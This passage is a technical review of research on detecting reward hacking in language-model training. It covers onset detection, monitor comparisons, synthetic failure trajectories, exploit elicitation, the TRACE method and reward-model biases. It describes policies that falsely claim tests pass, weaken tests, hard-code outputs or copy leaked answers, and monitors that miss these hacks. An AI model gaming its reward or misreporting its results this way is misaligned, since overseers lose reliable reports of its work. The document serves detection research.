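OpenAI knew which words to look for. But investigators often know only that something seems wrong with a policy whose scores kept rising, and scores also rise when training succeeds.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and healthcare tasks using a reward with a known flaw. An AI judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 whenever the response had a particular feature, such as a favored word, a blessing, self-praise or a certain format. The researchers logged the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the total began to rise without any improvement in the rubric score.

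Six of the eight runs developed the problem. Wang and colleagues counted it as starting at the first step where both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had passed set thresholds. The start ranged from step 68 to step 478.

The failure tended to begin sooner when the feature had appeared mostly in good responses early in training. The odds of finding the feature were about the same in successful and unsuccessful responses in the run that went wrong first, but about half as high in successful ones in the run that went wrong last. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it. If so, an early high score for responses with the feature may partly reflect the quality of those answers.

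The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could find the starting point from ordinary logs, without seeing the bonus or being told the feature. The agent compares responses from early and late in training, proposes a feature that has become more common, and counts how often it appears. It then narrows down the step at which the feature became common and checks high-scoring responses from around that time. For comparison, two simpler monitors, one of which also saw the scores, read three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately.

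| Run | Actual start | Agent comparing checkpoints | Monitor without scores | Monitor with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 | 290 |
| Instructions, favored word | 116 | 132 | 169 | 190 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 383 | 283 | 263 |
| Healthcare, favored word | 91 | 86 | missed | missed |
| Healthcare, blessing | 68 | 75 | missed | missed |
| Healthcare, self-praise | 460 | 454 | missed | missed |

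The agent was off by 20 steps on average. Its largest error was on the format run, where the habit developed gradually and the starting point was uncertain by 142 steps. Both simpler monitors missed the same three runs, and seeing the scores did not help. A polite blessing at the end of a healthcare answer is visible as a problem only when hundreds of later answers end the same way. In a single answer, the blessing looks harmless and the high score looks deserved.

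Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found the problem in all six runs, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps depending on the model behind it. An investigator who only needs to know whether something changed may not need a specialized tool. But all six runs contained a fault, so the comparison gives little information about false alarms. Each fault was also a single bonus added to a small model's reward. Habits a model learns from a real judge's many overlapping preferences are probably harder to find.

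The investigator can compare responses to the same or similar prompts from early and late in training and list the features that have become more common. Each feature is only a candidate, because a policy also changes as it improves. The investigator can then check whether responses to individual prompts score higher with the feature than without it, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

### Judging a new policy from an old policy's logs

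Sometimes the only available logs come from an earlier version of the policy. An exploratory study, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, examined whether such logs can be used to detect that a newer version games its reward. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, played the word-guessing game Wordle. The flawed reward gave too much credit for correct letters in the wrong place, while the true measure rewarded solving the puzzle quickly.

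The study used importance sampling, which estimates how a new policy would score by reweighting the old policy's games. A game that the new policy would be twice as likely to play counts double. The method fails when the new policy plays very differently, because a few games then carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size, expressed here as a share of the 2,000 logged games, measures how many games effectively contribute to the estimate. The study treated estimates with a share below 0.05 as unreliable.

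| New policy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Slightly different, about equally good | 0.64 |
| Worse on both measures | 0.12 |
| Much better on both measures | 0.03 |
| Three that gamed the reward | 0.00 each |

The estimates broke down for every policy that gamed the reward, but also for the one that had honestly become much better at Wordle, so a breakdown shows that a policy has changed a lot but doesn't show that it has learned to cheat. The study also compared one of the cheating policies with an honest one that had moved about as far from the original. None of six statistics from the logs passed a test, set in advance, for detecting cheating specifically.

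Judging a policy required playing new games and scoring them on both the flawed reward and the true score. After extra training, one cheating policy solved 64.5% of its puzzles, up from 53.0%, and its flawed reward rose from 0.390 to 0.527. Those two measures alone would have suggested an improvement, but its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it took longer to finish.

These results come from a single random seed, one flawed reward and a tiny model. The cheating policies learned to cheat by imitating a scripted player, because seven attempts to produce cheating through reinforcement learning had failed. Policies that discover an exploit on their own may leave different traces in the logs.

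One result had to be withdrawn because it had met the threshold for cheating partly by luck. The policy appeared to have lost 0.051 on the true measure, but two repeat runs with a more precise test gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002. An investigator who searches a long log for the failure with the most striking score runs the same risk, and should compare that failure with a fresh set of responses before reporting how far it stands out.

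## Building failure trajectories that training never produced

Matched comparisons need examples of the failure, and an investigator may not have any. The customer who reported it may have lost the transcript, or the log may cover only a sample of episodes. The failure may be so rare that a thousand new responses from the policy don't contain it. Developers who want to test a reward before training with it have no training episodes. In these cases the investigator has to build synthetic failure trajectories and score them.

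The results are all first-time scores, so they describe the reward and not what happened in training.

The scorer determines how realistic the trajectories have to be. Style doesn't affect a verifier that runs unit tests, so a crude wrong function works as well as a polished one. Reward models and AI judges score the whole text, so a gap between two scores could come from the fault, the length, the tone or one clumsy sentence. The methods below are ordered roughly from least to most realistic.

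### Hand-written cases and templates

Suppose the failure is an agent that says its tests pass when they don't. The investigator can take two short transcripts, one in which two of 14 tests fail and one in which all of them pass, and write two endings for each:

| Test results in the transcript | Ending | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests fail | "All 14 tests pass." | The failure |
| Two tests fail | "12 tests pass and two fail." | Good response |
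| All tests pass | "All 14 tests pass." | Near miss: same words, but true |
| All tests pass | "12 tests pass and two fail." | Near miss: sounds candid, but false |

A scorer that checks the claim against the test results should score the second ending higher in the first transcript and the first ending higher in the second. If "All 14 tests pass" scores 0.8 higher in both transcripts, the scorer is rewarding good news regardless of the test results. Without the near misses, the investigator would see only that the failure scored well.

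Writing cases by hand gives the investigator full control of the fault and certainty about the labels. For a verifier, a known good answer, a known bad one, and a few borderline ones may be enough. For a learned scorer, hand-written cases are weaker evidence because there are few of them and they are all in the investigator's style, which may be very different from the policy's.

Fixed templates make it easy to produce many pairs of responses. The investigator writes one sentence frame for the good response and one for the bad, then fills the gaps from a list of topics. A thousand pairs take little more work than ten, and both responses in a pair can have the same length and tone. However, any quirk in the wording appears in every pair, and the pairs test only one way of committing the fault, however many topics they cover.

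### Asking a model to write the failure

A language model can rewrite a real response so that it contains a named fault. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* to test a scorer before using it in training. The scorer uses a rubric to grade answers to questions about images. When a criterion has a definite answer, the scorer extracts the answer from the response and a program checks it. The scorer judges the other criteria itself.

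The rewriting model received the question, the original response, the rubric and a description of one fault. It returned a new response and a verdict on every criterion, since a response with one fault can still deserve credit on other criteria. Two other AI judges checked the verdicts and confirmed that the response had the intended fault. A program then removed responses that accidentally included the right answer. For the hardest category, the researchers first searched for tricks that earned undeserved credit, such as replacing the answer with impressive jargon.

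They kept 250 responses of each kind. The table gives the rate at which the scorer wrongly awarded credit, with and without the program that checks extracted answers:

| Fault | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis but no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant response | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible answer | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Trick designed to fool the scorer | 18.0% | 21.2% |

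On ordinary responses, the scorer's accuracy was 95.0% with the program and 95.3% without it. Anyone who tested only those responses would have concluded that the program was unnecessary.

Rewriting preserves much of the original's content and format, so the pair is usually closer to what the policy writes than a template is. But the rewriting model may change more than the fault, for example by tidying the grammar or adding a confident opening. To measure the effect of these changes, the investigator can have the same model rewrite the original without adding a fault. If the original scores 1.0, the neutral rewrite 1.6 and the faulty rewrite 1.8, rewriting accounts for 0.6 of the increase and the fault for 0.2.

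A model can also write a whole agent episode. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to write coding conversations that average 26 turns. Their benchmark has 517 of them, 268 with at least one reward hack and 249 without. The model wrote each benign conversation to resemble a particular kind of hack but be legitimate, so these work as near misses. Three software engineers reviewed the results and accepted about 81%, rejecting the rest as unrealistic or mislabeled.

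The benchmark tests whether AI monitors can spot hacks. The best monitor, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when it saw several trajectories together but 45% when it judged them one at a time. People or models who label synthetic failures may also do better when they see several episodes together. An investigator could use the transcripts to test an AI judge or a reward model. They are less useful for testing a verifier because the tool use is simulated, so there is no real final state for the verifier's tests to run on.

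### Searching for responses that the reward model misjudges

The methods so far require the investigator to name the fault in advance. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, instead use the reward model to guide a search for its own mistakes. Their method, REFORM, looks for text that is clearly good or clearly bad but gets the wrong score. To find bad responses with high scores, it works as follows:

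1. Train a policy on preference data with the labels swapped, so that it tends to write bad responses.
2. At each point in a new response, list the five tokens that this policy considers most likely.
3. Add the token with the highest value of (reward model's score for the text so far) + α × log(policy's probability of the token).
4. When the response is complete, keep it if it outscores the preferred response in the original data.

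α sets how strongly the search favors fluent text. The five-token limit is meant to keep the response bad while the search steers it toward text that the reward model scores highly. The score for unfinished text is only a stand-in, because the reward model scores complete responses. REFORM looks for good responses with low scores by starting from an ordinary policy and steering toward low scores.

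One prompt asked what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. A response that suggested dirt or cat litter scored 0.73, while REFORM found a refusal that scored −3.56. But the refusal was full of nonsense words such as "rabbbiath", so it may have deserved some of its low score. In another example, a misspelled answer to a question about stealing personal data scored 6.03, compared with 3.38 for the dataset's preferred response. The preferred response also helped with the theft, so this error is less serious than it first appears.

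These examples show why someone has to read what the search returns. The two reward models in the study also ranked only 63% and 69% of ordinary test pairs correctly, so a misranked pair was not hard to find. REFORM was better than simpler methods, such as asking a language model for variations, at finding good responses with low scores. It had no clear advantage in finding bad responses with high scores, which are usually what someone investigating a misbehaving policy wants. When Pathmanathan and Huang let the search consider ten or more tokens at each point, it found more of these bad responses, but the text became harder to read.

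REFORM is most useful for testing a reward before training, when nobody knows which faults to look for. Its results show what text the reward model can be made to approve, but they are weak evidence about any particular policy, which may never write it.

### Sampling the failure from the policy

The most realistic synthetic failures come from the policy under investigation. If it fails in a proportion p of its responses, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure is

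log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

At a rate of 0.029%, that is about 10,300 samples. EleutherAI, an open research group, measured this rate early in an experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Each coding problem had two verifiers, one with a known flaw and one without, and the prompts hinted at the flaw. A solution counted as an exploit if it passed the flawed verifier and failed the secure one, so every sample had a label.

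To get exploits from fewer samples, EleutherAI used a technique it calls reasoning interpolation:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, the donor, on coding questions followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between.
2. Have the donor answer the questions with reasoning.
3. Take the first few words of the donor's reasoning, place them at the start of the original model's reasoning, and let the original model continue.

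The fine-tuning never touches the donor's reasoning directly, so the reasoning should still resemble the original model's while leading toward an exploit. EleutherAI compared this with opening words from a donor based on a different model, Qwen 3 8B, and with words that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the purpose. These are the exploit rates at the first checkpoint:

| Source of the opening words | 5 words | 100 words |
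|---|---|---|
| Donor from the same model | 4.1% | 18.6% |
| Donor from a different model | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Five words from the same-model donor raised the rate about 140-fold, which cuts the 10,300 samples to about 72. The original model was also about 440,000 times more likely to produce these words than Claude's, with log-probabilities of −15.8 and −28.8 respectively.

The method was much worse at estimating how often the model would exploit a flaw on its own. EleutherAI reweighted the samples by how likely the opening words were, the same importance sampling that failed in the Wordle study. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about three in a billion, which was 100,000 times too low. At a later checkpoint, it was 1.4, although a probability can't exceed 1.

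EleutherAI found a likely reason for the low estimates by examining the natural exploits. At the third checkpoint it measured, 62.5% of the 56 exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. In those cases, the model had reasoned normally and happened to write code that exploited the flaw. The donor's opening words instead produce episodes in which the model sets out to cheat. An AI judge that reads the reasoning might penalize the deliberate exploits and approve the accidental ones, so a test set needs both.

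EleutherAI also found that rising estimates predicted which exploits the model would eventually learn, and the ranking had no errors by the second cutoff. The test mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other material, which is far easier than detecting problems in a normal training run. The model learned the exploits through supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning may produce failures in a different order.

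For re-scoring, the investigator should mark which words came from the donor. A verifier will ignore those words, but a judge that reads the reasoning will score them along with the policy's own text.

### Editing a copy of a real episode

With even one real failure, the investigator can change one part of it at a time and see how the score responds. Suppose an agent's final message falsely claims that all tests pass, and a reward model scores four versions of the message:

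| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, with the false claim | 2.4 |
| Claim deleted | 1.1 |
| Neutral sentence of the same length in its place | 1.5 |
| Honest report of the failing test in its place | 0.9 |

Deleting the claim lowers the score by 1.3, but putting a neutral sentence in its place recovers 0.4, so the claim itself is worth about 0.9. The most useful comparison is in the last row, where the agent earned 1.5 more by lying than it would have by reporting the failure.

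Removing an action is harder than removing a sentence. If the agent weakened a test halfway through the episode, the investigator has to restore the environment, skip that action, carry out the rest and run the verifier again. Later actions may no longer make sense, for instance if they edit a file that the skipped action would have created. The result is clearest when the suspect action comes near the end of the episode.

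Removing one step at a time can also miss the cause. Suppose the agent both hard-coded the expected outputs and weakened the tests. If the investigator removes only one of these tricks, the other still produces a reward of 1, so neither appears to affect the reward. Removing both lowers it to 0. The investigator should therefore test suspect steps together as well as separately.

Sometimes the right change is to the prompt. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained small models on math problems whose prompts included the correct answer, disguised as the problem number. One model answered 75.2% of problems correctly with the right number, 19.6% with no number and 1.3% with a wrong one. A model trained without the leak scored between 27.1% and 27.6% in all three conditions. Using a wrong number is a stricter test than removing the number, because a model that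 merely benefits from the leak might recover without it, but one that copies will also copy a wrong answer.

The copying model's written reasoning often looked respectable. It would work through a problem, make a mistake, then "correct" itself to the leaked answer. The researchers' method for detecting this, called TRACE, cuts the reasoning short:

1. Keep only the first part of the reasoning, for example 10% of it.
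2. Add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
3. In math, sample five answers, score them with the training reward and take the average.
4. Repeat with longer and longer portions, plot the average reward against the portion kept, and calculate the area under the curve.

With invented rewards for two episodes that both end in success, the calculation looks like this:

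| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied answer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.975 |
| Worked-out answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.275 |

The model that copied could have earned nearly all its reward without reasoning. TRACE flags an episode if its area exceeds the model's average before reinforcement learning.

The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and reaches 1 for a perfect detector. On math problems with leaked answers, TRACE scored between 0.88 and 0.96 for four models, while a much larger model that read the reasoning scored between 0.52 and 0.76. TRACE also worked when the flaw was in the verifier, which accepted any negative number as correct. On coding problems with leaked solutions, TRACE scored only 0.59 and 0.65, but the model reading the reasoning scored 0.05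 and 0.16.

A large area shows that the policy didn't need its reasoning to earn the reward. This can happen without cheating if the problem is easy or the answer is easy to guess, as in a multiple-choice question. If the model already cheated before reinforcement learning, for example by copying leaked answers, the threshold will be too high and TRACE will miss some cases. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest setting the threshold using a small set of problems known to have no loopholes.

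This TRACE, a 2025 method that measures how early a real episode could have earned its reward, is unrelated to the 2026 TRACE benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues, which is a collection of synthetic episodes. Reports that a team "used TRACE" should specify which one.

### When templates and real outputs disagree

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, built failures in two ways and got different results from the same reward model. They studied summaries that silently change what the source claims. They created 940 pairs of documents, written like reports of large research studies. Each pair differs only in the central claim, which in one version agrees with what language models believe and in the other contradicts it. A faithful summary reports the claim either way, though it may add a separate disclaimer.

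The models they tested included Tulu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. After supervised fine-tuning, the smaller Tulu 3 model was faithful to 95.9% of the agreeing documents and 89.6% of the contradicting ones, a gap of 6.3 points. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It widened the gap to 26.1 points. In the larger model, the share of summaries on safety topics that stated the opposite of their source rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The preferences seemed a likely cause, so the researchers scored faithful and unfaithful responses with the reward model released alongside Tulu 3.

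They first built the responses from templates, to keep length, tone and fluency the same within each pair. With one pair for a summary and one for a short answer to a question, the 940 items gave 1,880 comparisons:

| Topic | Pairs | Faithful response preferred | Average lead of the faithful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective (politics, history, open scientific questions) | 612 | 97.4% | +3.23 |
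| Safety | 772 | 78.6% | +0.78 |
| Capability (facts and math) | 496 | 78.0% | +1.19 |

The reward model scored faithful responses higher overall, which rules out the simple theory that it rewards rewriting the source. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the gap in scores is smallest where the failure is most common. On safety topics, it is about a quarter as large as on subjective ones.

Results varied widely within both safety and capability. Within safety, the faithful response scored higher in 93.9% of pairs on one kind of social bias but only 50.0% on health misinformation. Within capability, it scored higher in 95.7% of pairs on hard math problems but only 23.1% when the source stated a falsehood. So the weak preference isn't specific to safety. The reward model did worst where a faithful response had to repeat a falsehood, perhaps because such a response looks like a wrong answer.

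The researchers then repeated the comparison with real outputs. An AI judge had labeled summaries from training checkpoints as faithful or unfaithful, and the researchers paired one of each from the same model. On safety topics, the faithful response scored 0.071 points lower than the unfaithful one (p = 0.49), and 0.136 points lower when both came from the same training step (p = 0.12). Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the real outputs don't show that the reward model prefers unfaithful summaries. But they are clearly inconsistent with the +0.78 from the templates, since the first p-value implies an approximate 95% range of −0.27 to +0.13.

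Zahraei and colleagues attribute the disagreement to writing quality. A real unfaithful summary is usually a fluent, well-organized correction of the source, which raises its reward score. The unfaithful templates are cruder. The researchers treat the template result as the main one because it is the controlled comparison.

That choice suits the narrow question of whether a response's treatment of the source's claim affects its reward when everything else is equal. But an investigator usually wants to know whether training would have encouraged the failures that the policy really produced. The real outputs, which were fluent, are better evidence for that question. On safety topics, they give no sign that the reward model would have discouraged the failure.

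The crude templates also make the controlled result less certain. If the unfaithful template reads worse than the faithful one, some of the 0.78 lead comes from style. The real pairs also have a weakness. The description requires only that both responses come from the same model, so they may summarize different documents, in which case differences between the prompts can shift the scores.

The researchers also scored real outputs from successive steps of DPO training. On safety topics, the faithful summaries scored lower at all ten steps for Tulu 3, significantly so at four of them. They also scored lower at all eight steps for another open model, OLMo 3, by 0.40 to 0.50. Neighboring checkpoints of one model write similar summaries, so these eighteen negative results are closer to two. The reward model is also Tulu 3's own, so the OLMo 3 scores test how it rates another model's writing.

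### Whether the Tulu 3 reward model was a training reward

The reward model that produced these scores probably didn't supply the reward at any stage of Tulu 3's training, so it would probably be a mistake to report them as the training reward. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, DPO learns directly from preference pairs without scores from a separate model, and the final reinforcement learning stage used rewards from verifiers. The reward model may still have had a smaller part, such as labeling some pairs or providing the critic's starting weights. An investigator would need the training configuration to find out.

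The scores are therefore indirect evidence about what trained the policy. They show how one model generalized from human or AI preferences, and the policy may have generalized differently from similar examples. Zahraei and colleagues say their measurement concerns the preference data and the reward model rather than DPO itself. They suspect that the DPO pairs often marked faithful summaries of objectionable sources as the rejected response. Someone with the preference data could test this more directly by finding the pairs that include such summaries and counting how often the faithful one was rejected.

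Two of their other experiments examine the training more directly. In the first, they sampled 128 summaries of each document from the final OLMo 3 model, labeled them, and calculated how strongly earlier checkpoints favored the faithful ones. Because every checkpoint was scored on the same summaries, any change had to come from the model. The preference for faithful summaries fell noticeably at the DPO stage on safety topics but barely changed on other topics.

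In the second, they ran Tulu 3's DPO stage again with 1,119 pairs in which the faithful summary was always the preferred response. The gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. This is stronger evidence than any score that the choice of pairs matters. But the new run appears to have used only these pairs, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out the original data. The researchers didn't measure whether the retrained model became less capable or less safe.

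### Rules for a usable set

- Match length and style within each pair, then test the match. The investigator can build some placebo pairs in which both responses are faithful but come from the two different templates or rewriting prompts. If one side still leads by 0.5, a 0.5 lead in the real test means nothing.
- Build the failure in at least two ways and report the results separately. Pooling 1,000 template pairs with 50 real ones would produce an average that is almost entirely about the template.
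- Get labels from someone other than the author of the failure, and never from the reward under test. An AI judge can do most of the work if people check a sample from every construction. Zahraei and colleagues compared their judge with five annotators and found close agreement, but on only 100 items, all from one model's outputs.
- Put real outputs beside the templates, using the same prompts and the policy version under investigation. If the failure is too rare to sample, use reasoning interpolation or a rewrite of one of the policy's own responses.
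- Report each fault and topic separately, and count prompts as well as pairs. The 1,880 template comparisons covered 940 items, and two comparisons on the same item are not independent.

A first test of a reward model can manageably use 50 prompts. Each needs a real good response, a neutral rewrite of it, a rewrite with the fault, and a real failure if the policy can produce one. If the reward model favors the fault in both the rewrites and the real outputs, the finding is fairly secure. If the rewrites and the real outputs give different results, the investigator should read the pairs with the largest gaps before reporting either result, since a few examples often reveal a difference in writing quality.

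## Why learned reward models misjudge unfamiliar behavior

A reward model can give meaningless scores to even a well-built set of failures if it was never trained on anything like them. It is trained on comparisons between certain kinds of responses, often a few samples from a few language models on everyday prompts. It will also score any other text, but those comparisons don't determine what the score will be.

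### How equally good fits give opposite scores

Suppose that responses differ in only two features, correctness and fluency, each either +1 or −1. The reward model's score is

a × correctness + b × fluency

where neither a nor b is negative. In the training data the two features always agree, so every comparison is between a correct, fluent response and a wrong, clumsy one. The first scores a + b and the second −(a + b), a gap of 2(a + b). The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on gaps, so the labels can determine the sum of a and b but not how it divides between them. If labelers choose the good response about 98% of the time, the best fit has a gap of 4, and every pair with a + b = 2 fits equally well.

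Then the policy writes a fluent but wrong response, which scores b − a:

| a | b | Correct and fluent | Wrong and clumsy | Fluent but wrong | Clumsy but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

All four reward models score the training responses identically, but their scores for the fluent, wrong response range from −2 to +2. The predicted chance that a judge prefers this response to the clumsy, correct one is 2% in the first row and 98% in the last. No number of additional comparisons of the same kind would narrow the range of scores.

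A few comparisons of a different kind would distinguish between the rows. If labelers see the fluent, wrong response next to the clumsy, correct one and choose the correct one 88% of the time, its reward must be 2 higher. Only the second row satisfies 2(a − b) = 2.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) measures this problem with a ratio called connectivity. For two reward models that training could produce, the numerator is the squared difference between their score gaps, averaged over the training comparisons. The denominator is the same average over the comparisons that will matter later. Connectivity is the lowest ratio among all such pairs of models. In the example, the first and last rows agree on every training gap, so the numerator is 0. Their gaps on the new comparison are −4 and +4, so the denominator is 8² = 64 and the connectivity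 is 0. The paper proves an upper limit on a reward model's error that has connectivity in the denominator. When connectivity is 0, the proof gives no limit on the error, however much data there is.

Training still has to produce some particular a and b, and details unrelated to the labels can determine which. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data. They diverged on unfamiliar data, and agreed even less when they came from separately pretrained networks. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama initially favored words about agency, while those built on Gemma favored words about communion, or connection with others. More preference data reduced the difference, but one family of reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences. That family's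 training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model, so other reward models may lose the bias sooner. Still, a score on an unfamiliar failure may partly reflect what the underlying network learned in pretraining, before it was trained on any comparisons.

### Features that stood in for quality

In real preference data, many surface features accompany quality often enough for a reward model to learn them, though fluency and correctness don't always agree. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in five reward models. One was an older model based on the DeBERTa network. The other four were near the top of the public rankings, including the first-place model.

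One test of length bias used three answers to each of a set of grade-school math problems: a wrong answer averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. Padding doesn't make an answer less correct, so it shouldn't affect how often the correct answer outscores the wrong one. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance with the short correct answers but usually scored the padded ones above the wrong ones. Several newer models were instead more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. An investigator therefore can't assume that a long failure scored high because of its length, since the length may have lowered its score.

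The second test added the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models scored a direct wrong answer above the same wrong answer with the hedge. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. This bias matters for many agent failures because an agent that falsely announces success sounds certain, while an honest report of a partial result tends to contain hedges.

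Fein and colleagues also tested whether the models agreed with a user who suggested an answer. They used only questions that the reward model had judged correctly without a suggestion, so any error was a change for the worse. The table shows how often each model then favored the user's answer:

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
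| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

A perfect model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. In the second column, a correct suggestion reduced the DeBERTa model's accuracy from 100% to 60.2%, which suggests that the extra sentence in the prompt disturbed its scores in some way besides making it favor agreement. AllenAI-Llama-8B more clearly favors the user's suggestion, whether it is right or wrong.

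Removing one direction from the reward model's internal activations reduced its biases about length, hedging and position in a list. This didn't work for agreement, because it also removed the model's preference for agreeing with users who were right. Anyone re-scoring a failure should leave such corrections out of the main score, since the policy wasn't trained with the corrected model.

Correctness can also have less effect on the score than it should. Pukdee and colleagues found this while building test pairs from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They sampled several solutions to each problem, checked the final numbers, and scored the solutions with a reward model. The scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped substantially, and some correct solutions scored below wrong solutions to the same problem. A reward model can add an arbitrary constant to all the scores for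 a prompt, which could explain some of the overlap but not the wrong rankings within a single problem.

The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but it was often enough that the researchers discarded every pair in which the correct solution didn't lead by at least 2 points. Each pair used the highest-scoring wrong solution available, which made the test harder. In the remaining pairs, correct solutions averaged around 25 and wrong ones around 15, but the two distributions still overlapped heavily.

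*Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) reports error rates for several reward models that scored language models' solutions against reference solutions. The worst had an error rate above 12% on GSM8K. On a harder set of problems, the best scored a wrong solution above the reference in 136 of 4,919 cases, or 2.76%. Those cases include correct solutions, so the error rate among wrong solutions must be higher. If a fifth of the solutions were wrong, it would be about 14%.

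### Behavior that no labeler compared

Stand-in features mislead a reward model even on familiar tasks. On an unfamiliar task, there may have been no relevant comparisons at all. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, survey several experiments that changed one part of the input at a time:

- Levine and colleagues measured a reward model's accuracy at 72.3% on familiar prompts and responses. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered it to 70.3%, and replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered it to 65.7%.
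- Lou and colleagues used multiplications of large random numbers, which were unlikely to appear in the reward model's training data. The scores varied far more than on familiar material.
- Zeng and colleagues found that a reward model trained on math still worked fairly well on physics and chemistry but did worse on psychology and history.

The random-word test is the least convincing of these, because random words also damage the responses and may make it harder to tell which one is better. Translation doesn't change the quality of the responses, and it caused a much smaller drop.

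Unfamiliar problems can distort a reward model's scores while leaving their order mostly intact. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a policy with a reward based on how sure a judge was that an answer was correct. The researchers had adjusted the judge's confidence using answers of mixed difficulty, then applied it to hard problems on which 83% of the answers were wrong. Correct answers should have scored 1 and wrong ones 0, but they averaged 0.73 and 0.41. With 0.5 as the passing mark, the judge recognized only 65% of the correct answers. A randomly chosen correct answer still outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 89% of the time, so comparing an answer's score with those of other answers would have been far more informative than the raw score. But these problems were only harder versions of a familiar task, and the order may not hold for a different kind of behavior.

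The way developers collect comparisons can leave gaps in the training data even for a familiar task. A common method is to sample N responses to a prompt and compare the best with a random one. Pukdee and colleagues show that as N grows, the comparisons concentrate on the very best responses, and few are between two middling ones. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, reward models trained with N = 2 were up to 10% more accurate than those trained with N = 8. With real prompts and far fewer comparisons, a small N caught up with a larger N but never surpassed it, so it is unclear how much a large N reduces accuracy in practice. Any reduction is likely to matter most for failures that look passable, because such responses are compared least often.

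### A policy that has moved away from the comparisons

Labelers usually compare responses from an early version of the policy or from other models. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy in ways that raise the reward model's score. If the reward model overrates a kind of response, training will tend to produce more of it, even if it was too rare to appear in the comparisons.

The simplest way to see this is to sample N responses and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that 60% of a policy's responses are wrong and score −2, 39% are correct and score 2, and 1% are wrong but contain something that the reward model scores at 3. The overrated response wins whenever it appears among the N samples, so the chance of ending up with a correct one is 0.99^N − 0.60^N:

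| Responses sampled | Average score of the winner | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 39% |
| 4 | 1.52 | 83% |
| 16 | 2.15 | 85% |
| 64 | 2.47 | 53% |
| 256 | 2.92 | 8% |

In over-optimization, the score rises at every step, while the true quality rises and then collapses. The standard early reference is a 2023 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which Pukdee and colleagues cite for the finding that output quality can fall when N, the number of sampled outputs, is too large.

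Later work found the same effect in many forms. *Helping or Herding?* reports that when one reward model picks the best response, other reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network overrate that response too. Averaging several reward models reduced the problem but did not remove it. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes policies that learned to write longer answers, to persuade human evaluators to accept wrong answers, or to pad a solution with correct but unnecessary steps. In one of the math experiments it covers, training collapsed when the only reward came from a model that scored individual steps.

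A policy can also be a poor match for its reward model from the start. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, with 17 different reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Three of the reward models were deliberately or unusually poor. The other 14 fall into three groups:

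| Built on | Preference data | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Picking the best of 16 responses | Policy after PPO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (nine models) | Tulu, alone or with Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 (two models) | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
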